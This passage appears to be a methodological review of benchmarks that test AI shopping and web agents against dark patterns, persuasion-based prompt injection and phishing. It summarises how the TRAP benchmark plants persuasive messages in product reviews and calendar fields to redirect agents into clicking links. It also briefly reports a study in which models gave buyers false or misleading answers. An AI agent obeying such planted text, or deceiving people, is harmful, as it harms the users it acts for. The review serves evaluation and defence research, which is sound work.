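A customer choosing between two shopping agents doesn't need to know how either compares with people, but a category such as urgency must mean the same thing for both agents. In DECEPTICON, Cuvin and colleagues ran four models on the same simple agent software, which allows a first check. Sneaking worked on GPT-4o in 81.3% of trials and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 70.8%, which makes GPT-4o look more susceptible. With urgency the order reversed, at 70.8% for GPT-4o and 87.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap between the models changes by 27 points from one category to the other, with a margin of error of about 18 points. That is probably more than chance, although searching through four models and six categories will turn up some reversals in any data.

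### Seven principles and six models

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested all seven of Cialdini's principles on several models. The benchmark, TRAP, belongs to research on prompt injection. The researchers planted messages in copies of six well-known sites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn, in places where an outsider could write, such as a product review or the location field of a calendar event. Each message combined one persuasion principle with one of five techniques aimed at language models rather than people. It also contained a button or a link, and the attack succeeded if the agent clicked it. The 35 combinations, each used with 18 ordinary tasks, made 630 items.

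| Model | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Attack success, all 630 items (%) | Attack success, the 80 items that worked on GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89 | 13 | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22 | 17 | 73.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83 | 20 | 90.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 27 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61 | 30 | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67 | 43 | 88.8 |

Social proof accounted for 18.1% of the 948 successful attacks and unity for 10.4%. Each principle appeared in 540 trials (90 items for each of six models), so social proof worked in about 32% of its trials, consistency in 31% and unity in 18%. The other four principles worked in 21% to 25% of their trials.

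The most effective principle differed by model: authority for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and reciprocity for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was weakest against consistency and reciprocity, and GPT-5 against social proof and consistency. Korgul and colleagues conclude that each model has its own weaknesses, and they may be right, but some of these differences could easily be noise. GPT-5's 80 failures average about 11 per principle, and even if all seven principles worked equally well, the highest count would reach about 16 by chance.

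### What the principles add

Every principle appeared with every technique and every task, so comparing the principles' average rates is reasonable. But all 630 items contained a persuasive message. Without a version in which the same button has a neutral label, the results don't show whether social proof raised the click rate from 5% to 32% or from 30% to 32%.

A neutral button might well have attracted many clicks. In a separate comparison on one email task, Korgul and colleagues tested the same 35 messages with a button and with a link. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the buttons worked 66% of the time and the links 9%. On both GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 3.7, the buttons worked 46% of the time and the links 6%. The difference between the best and worst principles looks small next to the difference between buttons and links. The choice of model-directed technique, with success rates from 15% to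 31%, also mattered about as much as the choice of principle.

The principle may not be what makes a message work. In the researchers' example of social proof, other users have supposedly finished the task by taking the same step. An agent looking for instructions on how to finish its task could follow this message without any tendency to conform. The paper describes the vulnerabilities as "psychologically driven", but its design can't separate the effect of social influence from the effect of misleading directions.

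Small changes in wording also affected which model looked more susceptible. Korgul and colleagues rewrote up to 20% of the text in some messages so that they referred to the agent's task. On the copy of the food-delivery site DoorDash, the original messages worked on DeepSeek-R1 in eight of 35 trials and never worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rewritten ones worked on DeepSeek-R1 in seven trials and on Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. DeepSeek-R1 would therefore look clearly more susceptible in a test that used only the original messages, but no worse than Gemini in one that used only the rewritten messages.

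### A common order of difficulty

Despite these differences, the models tended to fail on the same items. The 80 items that worked on GPT-5 worked on DeepSeek-R1 88.8% of the time, compared with the 43% expected if the two models' failures were unrelated. The gap was larger for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which failed on 20% of all items but 90% of these 80. The results look roughly nested, as they would if the items had the same order of difficulty for every model and the weaker models also failed on easier items.

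In the other direction, only 26.0% of the items that worked on DeepSeek-R1 also worked on GPT-5. This asymmetry arises because DeepSeek-R1 failed on many more items. The two models failed together on 71 items, which make up 88.8% of GPT-5's 80 failures and 26.0% of DeepSeek-R1's 273. Even if DeepSeek-R1 had shared all of GPT-5's failures, the second figure would have been only 29% (80 / 273). Korgul and colleagues present the asymmetry as a finding and suggest that an attacker would do best to develop attacks against the most robust model, but the informative comparison is between 88.8% and the 43% expected if the models' failures were unrelated.

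Buttons explain part of that difference. They accounted for 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures and 191 of DeepSeek-R1's 273. If half of the 630 items had buttons, DeepSeek-R1 clicked about 61% of the buttons and 26% of the links. A set of items with the same mix of buttons and links as GPT-5's failures would then work on DeepSeek-R1 about 59% of the time, even if the two models had nothing else in common. About 30 percentage points of the difference remain unexplained.

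The message's position may explain some of the rest. On the LinkedIn copy, messages in a candidate's "About" section worked far more often than messages in a random post, presumably because the task sent agents to the candidate's profile. An item can therefore be "easy" for every model because agents are sure to read it and can click it without trouble.

This agreement suggests that the items rank models fairly consistently, which is useful for building one overall score for resistance to TRAP's attacks. But it is weak evidence that the seven principles mean the same thing across models. Showing that would require a model's failure on one social proof item to predict its failure on other social proof items better than it predicts failure on authority items. Six models would be too few to test this with any precision.

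### Larger models and longer reasoning

Llama 4 Maverick appears to be the second most resistant model in TRAP, but it completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks. Like the weaker agents in TrickyArena, it may look safe partly because it often got lost. This capability confound also complicates DECEPTICON's finding that larger models and longer reasoning make agents more vulnerable, which DECEPTICON calls an "inverse scaling law".

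| Model and setting | Completed the task (%) | Pattern worked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 11.7 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 11.5 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 23.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 38.6 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 256 reasoning tokens | 16.4 | 37.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2,048 tokens | 38.5 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16,384 tokens | 26.9 | 71.2 |
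| o3, low reasoning effort | 41.8 | 67.2 |
| o3, medium | 38.5 | 68.0 |
| o3, high | 40.4 | 70.2 |

The paper's appendix gives 43.8% rather than 38.5% for the smallest Qwen model, but the rise is large either way. Task completion also rose, from 11.7% to 38.6%. For the smallest model, the two rates add up to only 50%, and the outcomes can overlap, so neither happened in at least half of its trials.

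Among trials that had either outcome, we can estimate how often the pattern worked. The rate is at least 77% (38.5 / 50.2) for the smallest model, 84% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 76% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 74% for the largest. The true rates could be higher, depending on the overlap, so these minimums don't show that larger models were more resistant. But they are compatible with no increase in susceptibility.

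Cuvin and colleagues also tested six other openly available models and reported a failure rate for each, which seems to count trials where the model neither fell for the dark pattern nor avoided it. Dark patterns worked on Nemotron Nano and UI-TARS in 23.3% of trials, compared with 65.0% for GLM-4.5V and Qwen3-VL-8B. Human participants fell for 31.0%, so Nemotron Nano and UI-TARS appear less susceptible than people. However, Nemotron Nano failed in 70.0% of trials and UI-TARS in 65.0%. When failed trials are excluded, dark patterns worked on each of the six models in 67% to 78% of the remaining trials, and Nemotron Nano tied for the highest rate.

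That adjustment probably overcorrects. If a weak agent closes a manipulative pop-up and then gets stuck at the checkout, the adjusted rate leaves the trial out, even though the agent resisted the pattern. The same trial would have counted if the agent had accepted the offer. The raw rate makes weak agents look too resistant and the adjusted rate can make them look too susceptible, so the true rate is probably somewhere in between.

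The confound also appears in *Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 200 tasks. Without any defence, Qwen3-VL-4B fell for a deceptive element in 2.0% of tasks and UI-TARS in 23.5%. But Qwen3-VL-4B completed only 6.5% of the tasks, while UI-TARS completed 43.5%. Among tasks that ended in either success or deception, the deception rates were 24% for Qwen3-VL-4B (four of 17) and 35% for UI-TARS (47 of 134). With so few of these tasks for Qwen3-VL-4B, this smaller gap could be chance.

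The confound explains Gemini's results less well. From the smallest to the middle reasoning budget, Gemini completed more tasks and fell for more patterns, which is consistent with the confound. From the middle to the largest budget, however, it fell for more patterns but completed fewer tasks, so longer reasoning may have made it more susceptible. But the percentages for these two budgets are consistent with a sample of 52 tasks, which would give the 13.5-point rise a margin of error of about 18 points. For o3, the differences between effort levels are too small to interpret. Reasoning may also affect categories differently, since Halimeh and colleagues found that it weakened the effect of defaults and strengthened that of a social cue.

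### Newer models on the same pages

Results from a 2026 model suggest that capability and susceptibility don't have to rise together. *Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested an agent using GPT-5.6-Luna on the 88 single-pattern cases in TrickyArena. The agent completed 80.7% of the tasks and fell for 29.5% of the patterns. The two most successful agents that Ersoy and colleagues tested with GPT-4o completed 56% and 60% of the tasks and fell for about 70% of the patterns. The agent software also differed, so the model alone may not explain the improvement.

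Yang and colleagues rank agents by safe task completion, the share of trials in which the agent finishes the task and no dark pattern works. An agent that avoids dark patterns but fails to finish the task gets no credit. On WebDecept, a benchmark of deceptive shopping tasks, one defence reduced the patterns' success rate from 37.5% to 9.5%, but the agent then completed only 10.2% of its tasks, and its safe completion rate fell from 28.6% to 5.4%. Because a low score can reflect either gullibility or incompetence, safe task completion is better for choosing a product than for measuring susceptibility.

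Even with this measure, the ranking of two models depended on the agent software used to run them. With the benchmark's default agent and no defence, GPT-5.6-Luna safely completed 60.2% of the single-pattern cases in TrickyArena, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 55.7%. With OpenAI's Codex as the agent software, GPT-5.6-Luna's rate was 46.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's was 64.8%. Testing with only one agent would therefore give little basis for saying which model is safer.

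### Phishing emails without the navigation

The capability confound should matter less if an agent has nothing to navigate. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) gave models one email at a time and asked them, as inbox assistants, to choose an action. The researchers developed fictional phishing emails separately for each of six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They counted an email as detected if the model reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, rated which persuasion principles each email contained.

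In 180 evaluations, the models missed 51 phishing emails and complied with 21. The associations reported here are phi coefficients, which measure the correlation between two yes-or-no variables on a scale from −1 to 1. The models were less likely to miss emails that used authority (−0.15) and emails that used scarcity or urgency (−0.20). They were more likely to miss emails that appealed to consistency (0.24), such as by presenting a request as the next step in work already under way, and emails with a friendly tone (0.19). A friendly tone had almost no association with compliance.

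These associations are weak. Tan and colleagues tested six principles against two outcomes, and only the link between consistency and missed emails would remain significant after correcting for the twelve tests. The six models also received different emails. If the emails written for the most susceptible model happened to use consistency most often, the pooled data would show an association even if consistency had no influence on any model. This concern is realistic because Qwen3.7-Plus missed every phishing email in its final test batch, while Claude Sonnet 5 missed none.

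A small experiment gives the associations some support. When the researchers replaced the consistency framing with authority and urgency, detection rose from 25% to 100% for GPT-5.4 and from 67% to 100% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The percentages suggest that each condition had only about 12 phishing emails, and the new emails may have differed from the originals in other ways.

If the result holds up, it poses a problem for the category names, because the same label can describe a cue that exposes an attack in one setting and helps it succeed in another. Urgent demands from someone in authority are a textbook sign of phishing, so an inbox assistant may treat them as a warning. In TRAP, authority was the most effective principle against DeepSeek-R1, and the typical message was a fake site policy that seemed to block the agent's task. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it isn't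 clear which accounts for the contrast.

Tan and colleagues also tested nine models on the same 11 phishing emails and nine harmless ones. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each detected at least ten of the 11 phishing emails. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen-Turbo and Qwen-Max each detected at most one. On this test, which required no navigation, several of the smaller and older models were more susceptible, whereas DECEPTICON found that larger models were.

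The detection scores still don't reflect one difference between the resistant models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100%, but it also took one of the four actions that count as detection on all nine harmless emails. Archiving a routine email is sensible, so this rule can't distinguish suspicion from ordinary filing. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly reported ten of the 11 phishing emails and four of the nine harmless ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reported all 11 phishing emails and only one harmless one. Two models with the same detection rate could therefore differ considerably in how well they tell phishing from ordinary mail.

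### When models do the manipulating

Research on models as manipulators is another reason to distrust single rankings. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) placed six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in situations that rewarded misleading others. They ranked the models by how much each one manipulated in each of five environments: bargaining, debate, sales, a hiring-style committee and a game about contributing to a common fund. The instructions in these runs allowed manipulation.

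The models' rankings in one environment were almost unrelated to their rankings in another. For example, the most manipulative model in debate was the least manipulative in sales. The average rank correlation across the ten pairs of environments was 0.055, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed rankings. Four of the correlations were negative, and none exceeded 0.55.

With only six models, the correlation for any one pair is very imprecise. The average is more informative, with a standard error of about 0.14 if the rankings are unrelated. A strong common ranking is therefore unlikely, but a weak one is still possible. The environments also used different measures. In sales, Zaman and colleagues counted false or misleading answers to a buyer's questions, whereas in debate they measured whether the model shifted the jurors' beliefs. A persuasive model could score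 high in debate and still answer a buyer honestly, so the rankings may disagree partly because debate measures skill and sales measures willingness to deceive.

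## What a valid manipulation benchmark for agents would need

The ranking of models can change with the category, the wording of a message and the agent software, so benchmark builders have to decide early what the categories are for. They could drop the human categories and derive new ones from the behaviour of agents, or keep the human names but apply them only to pages. They could also add forms of influence that work on machines but hardly affect people.

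### Starting again with new categories

Sühr and colleagues argue in a position paper for replacing human psychological tests when evaluating AI models. They compare giving a model such a test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Developers calibrate a test on a particular population, which does not include language models, and the construct it measures may make sense only for people. Sühr and colleagues therefore say researchers should look for dimensions on which models' behaviour differs, even if those dimensions mean nothing for people, and be ready to drop human ones such as anxiety.

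They also want tests that a false theory would probably fail. Finding that a model's average personality scores resemble people's is not such a test, because a model that gave the same answer to every question could also score near the middle of the scale. The shared order of difficulty in SusBench has a similar weakness, because preselection would be hard for any respondent that tends to leave defaults unchanged, whatever the reason.

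The argument applies only partly to manipulation taxonomies. A personality questionnaire loses its calibration when researchers give it to models, but the dark-pattern lists were never calibrated. The lists therefore provide no validated human scale that researchers would lose by dropping them.

Starting again would also be slow. Besides what counts as a respondent and which models to sample, Sühr and colleagues leave two problems open: how a test can stay valid while models change so fast, and which constructs suit machines. Establishing a construct can take a long time. Their example is working memory, which psychologists proposed in 1974 and then spent decades of experiments distinguishing from short-term memory. AI researchers can work faster because they can change one thing in a model's input and rerun the model from a fresh start, but most shopping agents will be obsolete within a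 few years.

Sühr and colleagues also discuss the machine-learning researcher Moritz Hardt's opposing view that benchmarks have driven progress without measuring any trait, because researchers can try anything that improves the score. The resulting rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, and commercial shopping agents are not. A leaderboard might still push developers to fix the failures it records.

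### Keeping the names for pages

Agents use a web that companies built to steer people. Ersoy and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which the US Federal Trade Commission and consumer protection networks abroad found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps they examined. An agent will encounter preselected boxes whether or not it has anything like human inertia. "Preselection" can therefore describe a hazard for both people and agents, just as "black ice" describes the same hazard for a human driver and a self-driving car.

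CAVEAT, the marketplace benchmark by Li and colleagues, comes close to this approach. They drew its eight steering practices from academic research and regulators' guidance and describe each by how it appears on the page. In drip pricing, for example, the listed price omits costs that the user's request makes unavoidable, and these costs appear only later in the purchase. This description doesn't refer to any bias, so it applies equally to any respondent.

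Pages with the same label can have very different effects. ABxLab used two sentences for each type of nudge. Averaged over the 17 models, the claim that Wirecutter had made the product its top pick had the largest effect of the ten sentences, much larger than some of the others. Across sentences and experiments, effects ranged from negligible to over 50 percentage points. Cherep and colleagues conclude that nudges of one theoretical type do not all work alike. A benchmark can reasonably group pages under "authority", but it would need more than two sentences to give an authority score.

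### Influence aimed at machines

A list of manipulation tactics based on people will miss those that companies develop for agents. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) describes one kind, the mecha-nudge, which is a change in how options are presented that systematically influences AI agents without making the environment materially worse for human decisions. For example, a seller might add "high customer satisfaction" to a listing, which would do little for a shopper who can already see the reviews but might sway an agent. Sellers can produce this effect unintentionally by copying successful listings. Unlike prompt injection, a mecha-nudge leaves the agent all its options.

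Their formal account builds on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how one party influences another's decision by choosing what information to reveal. They measure how much a text helps a given kind of predictor to foresee a decision:

usable information = uncertainty without the text − uncertainty with the text

Usable information is measured in bits, and a yes-or-no decision that is equally likely to go either way has one bit of uncertainty. The amount of usable information in a text depends on the predictor, which can be a person or a language model, so the same text can hold more for machines than for people. The designer of a mecha-nudge maximises the machine-usable information about the desired decision without letting the human-usable information fall by more than a set tolerance.

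Frey and Ethayarajh looked for this in over six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. GPT-5-mini decided whether to select each listing, and the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict those decisions with and without the listing's text. Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 held 0.645 bits of usable information. Later ones held 0.143 bits more, which is 40% of the 0.355 bits that remained. The typical probability that the predictor gave to the actual decision rose from about 78% to 86%.

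The increase shrank to 0.117 bits after controlling for price, reviews and similar factors. Rewriting old listings with GPT-5-mini added only 0.019 bits, so AI-polished wording probably doesn't explain the increase. Drug descriptions, which follow fixed templates, showed no change over the same period. For human readers, the later Etsy listings held 0.015 fewer bits, with a 95% interval from 0.044 fewer to 0.014 more. This figure is less reliable than the machine one because it comes from participants' own estimates of how well someone could predict their choices from the listing.

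The study is observational and does not claim that the arrival of AI agents caused the change. Its measure also captures only how predictable a decision is, not which way it goes. The word "junk", for example, made GPT-5-mini's rejections easier to predict. A more honest description of a poor product could therefore count as a mecha-nudge, even though it would help the buyer. The results are good evidence that listings have become easier for machines to judge, but they do not yet provide tricks that a benchmark could reproduce.

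A benchmark builder could find such tricks by testing phrases on agents and people and keeping those that change only the agents' choices. Pages containing these phrases could not be used to compare people with agents, because selecting them this way guarantees that people will look more resistant. They would be useful in a separate part of the benchmark that compares agents with each other.

Agent-specific categories can also describe failures instead of pages. After reading records of 200 attempts, Li and colleagues identified three recurring failures: agents stopped searching too early, adopted priorities that the user had never stated, and bought before they had settled a relevant fact. To test for invented priorities, the researchers gave GPT-5.6-Sol two equally important preferences, such as low weight and long battery life in a laptop, and changed only their order. The agent bought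 the inspected product that was best on the first-named preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. No dark-pattern taxonomy has a category for favoring the first-named preference. The study had no human group, so people may do this too.

A benchmark can combine these approaches by using names from human taxonomies for the pages and names drawn from agents' behaviour for the failures. Researchers should not use phrases such as "susceptible to authority" until they have evidence that agents' responses to different authority pages are correlated.

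### Scoring by the user's interests

Cuvin and colleagues list the harms that dark patterns cause: privacy leaks, unwanted notifications or engagement, and unexpected expense. A benchmark can score such harms without taking a view on the designer's intent or the respondent's biases. When an agent shops for someone, the harms that count are those to that person.

A scored item needs an element that changes how the page presents the choice, and an outcome that is worse for the user if the respondent goes along with that element. Harm alone is not enough, since a shop that openly charges too much harms its customers without manipulating them. CAVEAT makes harm easy to check because each task has a single best product, so any other purchase is a loss by the user's own standard. This makes the tasks somewhat less realistic, because real shoppers often want things that conflict.

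A valid benchmark would need to give people and agents the same instructions. People shopping for themselves have tastes that may protect them from a nudge, and a researcher can't easily tell whether they chose badly. Human participants could shop for a customer described to them and earn a bonus for meeting that customer's wishes. That would make the comparison fairer, but the human scores would measure how people shop for someone else.

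Some pages should steer the agent towards the right answer. CAVEAT's marketplaces never favoured the best product, so an agent that avoided everything sponsored would gain an advantage without judging any product well. If a pre-ticked box sometimes matches what the user asked for, an agent that unticks every box will lose points.

The benchmark also needs a rule for scoring agents that stop to ask the user what they want. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a test for personal agents, includes matched cases in which the agent already has the user's preference in memory, so asking again only burdens the user. A manipulation benchmark could record asking as a separate outcome, crediting the agent when the request leaves the matter open and penalising it when the user has already answered.

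### Three versions of every page

Each task should come with a manipulative page, a neutral page and a clean page. For a preselected add-on, the manipulative page has the box already ticked, the neutral page offers the same add-on with an empty box, and the clean page has no add-on. Comparing the manipulative and neutral pages shows the effect of preselection. The clean page shows whether the respondent can do the task at all.

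Suppose that agents and people keep or choose the add-on at these rates.

| Respondents | Box already ticked (%) | Box empty (%) | Effect of preselection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| People | 50 | 10 | 40 |

A benchmark with only the ticked box would make agents look more susceptible than people, because agents bought the add-on 60% of the time and people 50%. Adding the neutral page shows that people were more susceptible, since preselection raised their purchase rate by 40 percentage points and the agents' by 20. The purchase rates are still useful because they show that the agents cost their users more money. The increases show what a ban on preselected boxes would achieve. It would prevent only a third of the agents' purchases (20 of 60), compared with four fifths of people's (40 of 50). The agents' main problem is that they buy add-ons nobody requested even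 without preselection, and their developers would have to fix that in another way.

The neutral page has to match the manipulative one as closely as possible except for the manipulation. Deleting a countdown timer, for example, also makes the page shorter and less cluttered, which may help an agent for reasons unrelated to the manipulation.

| Category | Manipulative page | Neutral page | Loss to the user |
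|---|---|---|---|
| Preselection | Insurance box starts ticked | Same box starts empty | Unrequested insurance |
| Urgency | Countdown beside a worse product | Delivery estimate of the same size in the same place | Worse product |
| Social proof | False claim that most customers choose a worse product | Plain product detail of the same length | Worse product |
| Obstruction | Cancelling takes six steps | Cancelling takes two steps | Subscription continues |
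| Hidden information | Fee appears at the last step | Same fee appears beside the price | Higher total than a rival product |

One experiment in CAVEAT shows why it helps for the control page to closely match the manipulated page. Li and colleagues moved one product that was not the best choice from its normal position to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Purchases of it rose from 0 to 48 in 60 attempts. Agents had already opened its page in 45 of 60 attempts when it was in its normal position, so greater visibility can explain only part of the increase. The researchers could not have learned this if they had removed the product from the control page.

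Builders should also choose the scale for effects before they see the results, because the scale can change which group appears more susceptible. In the add-on example, preselection multiplies the odds of taking the add-on by 2.25 for agents and by 9 for people, and people are also more susceptible when the effect is measured in percentage points. But if preselection raised the agents' rate from 50% to 70% and people's from 5% to 20%, the effect would be larger for agents in percentage points (20 against 15) and larger for people in odds (4.8 times against 2.3).

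Measuring a difference between two effects takes a lot of data. In the add-on example, estimating the 20-point difference between people and agents with a 10-point margin of error would take about 315 independent trials in each of the four cells.

Pages that manipulate every respondent are of little use for comparing respondents. With all eight steering practices switched on in CAVEAT's general-retail marketplace, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 at low reasoning effort never bought the best product, so those results cannot rank them. In a harder version with 2,112 products per task, GPT-5.6-Sol at high reasoning effort bought the best product in 90% of control attempts and in none of 50 attempts with the steering on. That result is alarming for anyone who relies on such an agent, but testing whether another agent does better would require milder pages.

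### A sample of pages

Test items are a sample from a much larger set of possible items, as *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out in its review of 445 language model benchmarks. Only 17.1% of those benchmarks used any random sampling, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it predates the main dark-pattern benchmarks for agents. Its reviewers also agreed with one another only moderately. SusBench and DECEPTICON report statistical uncertainty, but neither drew its pages at random from those an agent is likely to visit.

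A benchmark builder could start from a list of popular shops, travel sites and subscription services, pick sites at random, record the manipulative patterns on them and reproduce those patterns in the same proportions. The mix would then reflect what companies do, and patterns that are easy to turn into a template would no longer dominate.

The number of different pages limits how precise a category score can be, however many times each page is tested. If the true effect of a popularity claim varies from page to page with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the category's average effect is at least 14 points with two pages, but can fall to 4 points with 25 varied pages.

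Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private, because models may learn from published ones. A model that had seen TrickyArena during training might remove the warranty there but miss the same trick in another shop. To detect this, benchmark builders can write public and private pages to the same specification and compare the scores. If newer models do much better on the public pages while older ones do equally well on both, the newer models have probably learned from the public pages.

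### What the respondent sees and can do

Models should run on the same software and receive the same observation format, preferably with a second round in another format. Commercial agents use their own formats, which the builder can record but not change. Saving the exact input at every step lets the builder check later whether the tick or the fee reached the model. The builder also needs to record the reasoning setting, which can affect results. In CAVEAT's general-retail marketplace, with the steering on, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of attempts at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort.

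The format is harder to equalise when comparing agents with people. In ABxLab, agents read the page's code, while people chose between products in an interface made for the study, so a gap between the two groups could come from the format. A benchmark builder could add a group of people who read a plain-text version of each page. If they responded like people who saw the ordinary page, the format would be a less likely explanation for a gap between people and agents that read text.

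Bean and colleagues also advise testing supporting skills separately, which is the purpose of the clean page. Even without dark patterns, the best agent in TrickyArena's main comparison, Browser Use with GPT-4o, completed only 76.3% of its tasks, and WebArena and VisualWebArena completed 30.8%. A rule that agents must complete 90% overall would have excluded all six agents. A more practical rule would compare two agents only on tasks that both complete in at least nine of ten clean runs. These will tend to be the easier tasks, so the builder should also report how many tasks the rule excludes.

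A valid benchmark should check that an agent uses the information on the page, not only that it finishes the task. In ABxLab's main experiment, GPT-4.1 Nano was 88.8 points more likely to choose a product if it saw that product first, and ratings and prices had almost no effect on its choices. Nudges moved its choices by only 0.5 points, but this doesn't show that it can resist manipulation, because it largely ignored the other information too. The benchmark should therefore include some pages without nudges where one product is clearly better and its position varies. An agent that can't pick out that product shouldn't receive a susceptibility score.

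The scoring can also fail. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes task validity, where an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the capability, from outcome validity, where the result is positive if and only if the agent succeeded. For a manipulation benchmark, outcome validity means checking what happened to the user. TrickyArena's rule for the unrequested warranty comes close, since it counts a failure only if the agent left the warranty in the cart and clicked the checkout button. Recording the final order, the charges and the permissions granted would be better, because clicking the button doesn't guarantee that the order goes through.

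### Recruiting people and models

A benchmark with six categories and 20 tasks in each would need 240 pages, because each task would have a manipulative and a neutral version. Each person could do 20 tasks and see only one version of each, since anyone who did them all would become tired or suspicious. With 1,200 people, every page would get 100 responses, for a total of 24,000 trials, 15 times as many as DECEPTICON collected from people. Testing 30 models from several developers, with five runs per page, would add 36,000 trials. ABxLab ran more than 80,000 trials with agents, so collecting the human responses is probably the greater obstacle.

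Thirty models would be enough to check roughly whether those strongly affected by half of the urgency pages are also strongly affected by the other half. They would be too few to fit a detailed statistical model of six traits, particularly if many of them share training data.

Even a clear common factor might not measure resistance to manipulation. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed scores from a public leaderboard of language models. A standard factor model produced a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for model size. The factor disappeared when Kearns built a model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, with allowance for measurement error. This new model also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than scaling laws, which relate performance to size. In a manipulation benchmark,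 a general factor could likewise reflect skill at reading pages and clicking buttons. The analysis should control for clean-page performance, and for model size where developers disclose it, to see whether any differences in resistance remain.

### From page scores to comparisons

The builder should check and name the anchor pages before collecting data. The builder should then test invariance for both the effect of the manipulation and the raw pass rates.

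If invariance fails, or if there are too few models to test it, the benchmark can still report a profile of each category's effect on each respondent, without an overall score. An overall score depends on weights that few benchmark builders justify. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a plain average gives law nearly six times the weight. Similarly, a plain average over 50 pop-ups and ten hidden fees would give pop-ups five times the weight.

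A model's profile across categories can mislead, because the pages in one category may use stronger manipulation than the pages in another. If urgency moves a model by 30 points and preselection by 10, the model is not necessarily more prone to urgency. Comparing two respondents on the same pages within one category is safer, as long as nobody assumes that a gap between their results reflects a difference in a trait.

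### Checking scores against real losses

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies a standard requirement of psychological testing to agents: a score should correlate with an external criterion, such as performance in actual use. Few benchmark builders have made this easy to check. In Bean and colleagues' review, 53.4% of papers offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid, and fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

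For shopping agents, the criterion could be performance over a month of errands on live websites that the benchmark team did not build. Each agent would get a prepaid card and a test account for errands such as booking a trip, renewing an insurance policy and canceling a free trial. The researchers would record unwanted charges, subscriptions and disclosures of personal data, and compare them with a careful person's results on the same errands. They should report financial and privacy harms separately, since there is no obvious way to weigh a $12 fee against a leaked phone number.

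A correlation between benchmark scores and these losses would be encouraging, but 30 models are too few to estimate it precisely. If the observed correlation were 0.5, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. The score should also predict losses better than clean-page performance does. Otherwise, a company could predict them just as well with an ordinary competence test.

Agreement with another dark-pattern benchmark would be weaker evidence of validity. Sühr and colleagues point out that if existing tests do not measure what they claim to, a correlation with them counts against a new test. For instance, two benchmarks could agree closely because both penalise inaction and so reward agents that click a lot.

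### What each claim requires

Few benchmarks will meet all of these conditions, and many useful claims need only some of them.

| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| This agent fails on this page | Repeated fresh runs, scored by what happened to the user |
| This agent fails on pages of this kind | Many varied pages sampled from those it is likely to meet, with uncertainty calculated across pages |
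| The manipulation causes the failure | A neutral page that still offers the same choice |
| This model is worse than that one on these pages | The same pages, software, format and settings for both, and competence on the clean pages |
| This model is more susceptible than that one | The same, plus neutral pages and a ranking that survives new wording and different agent software |
| This agent will cost its users money | Scores that predict losses on live websites better than general competence does |
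| Agents lose more than people on these pages | The same tasks and instructions, with enough people and enough models for the claim to cover agents in general |
| Agents have more of a trait than people | Evidence that the trait exists in both groups, sound anchor pages, and invariance strong enough to compare averages |
| Agents resemble people in how they respond | Similar effects across many pages, and pages that group together in the same way for both |
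| Agents fail for the same reasons as people | Experiments in which changing one suspected cause at a time has similar effects on both |
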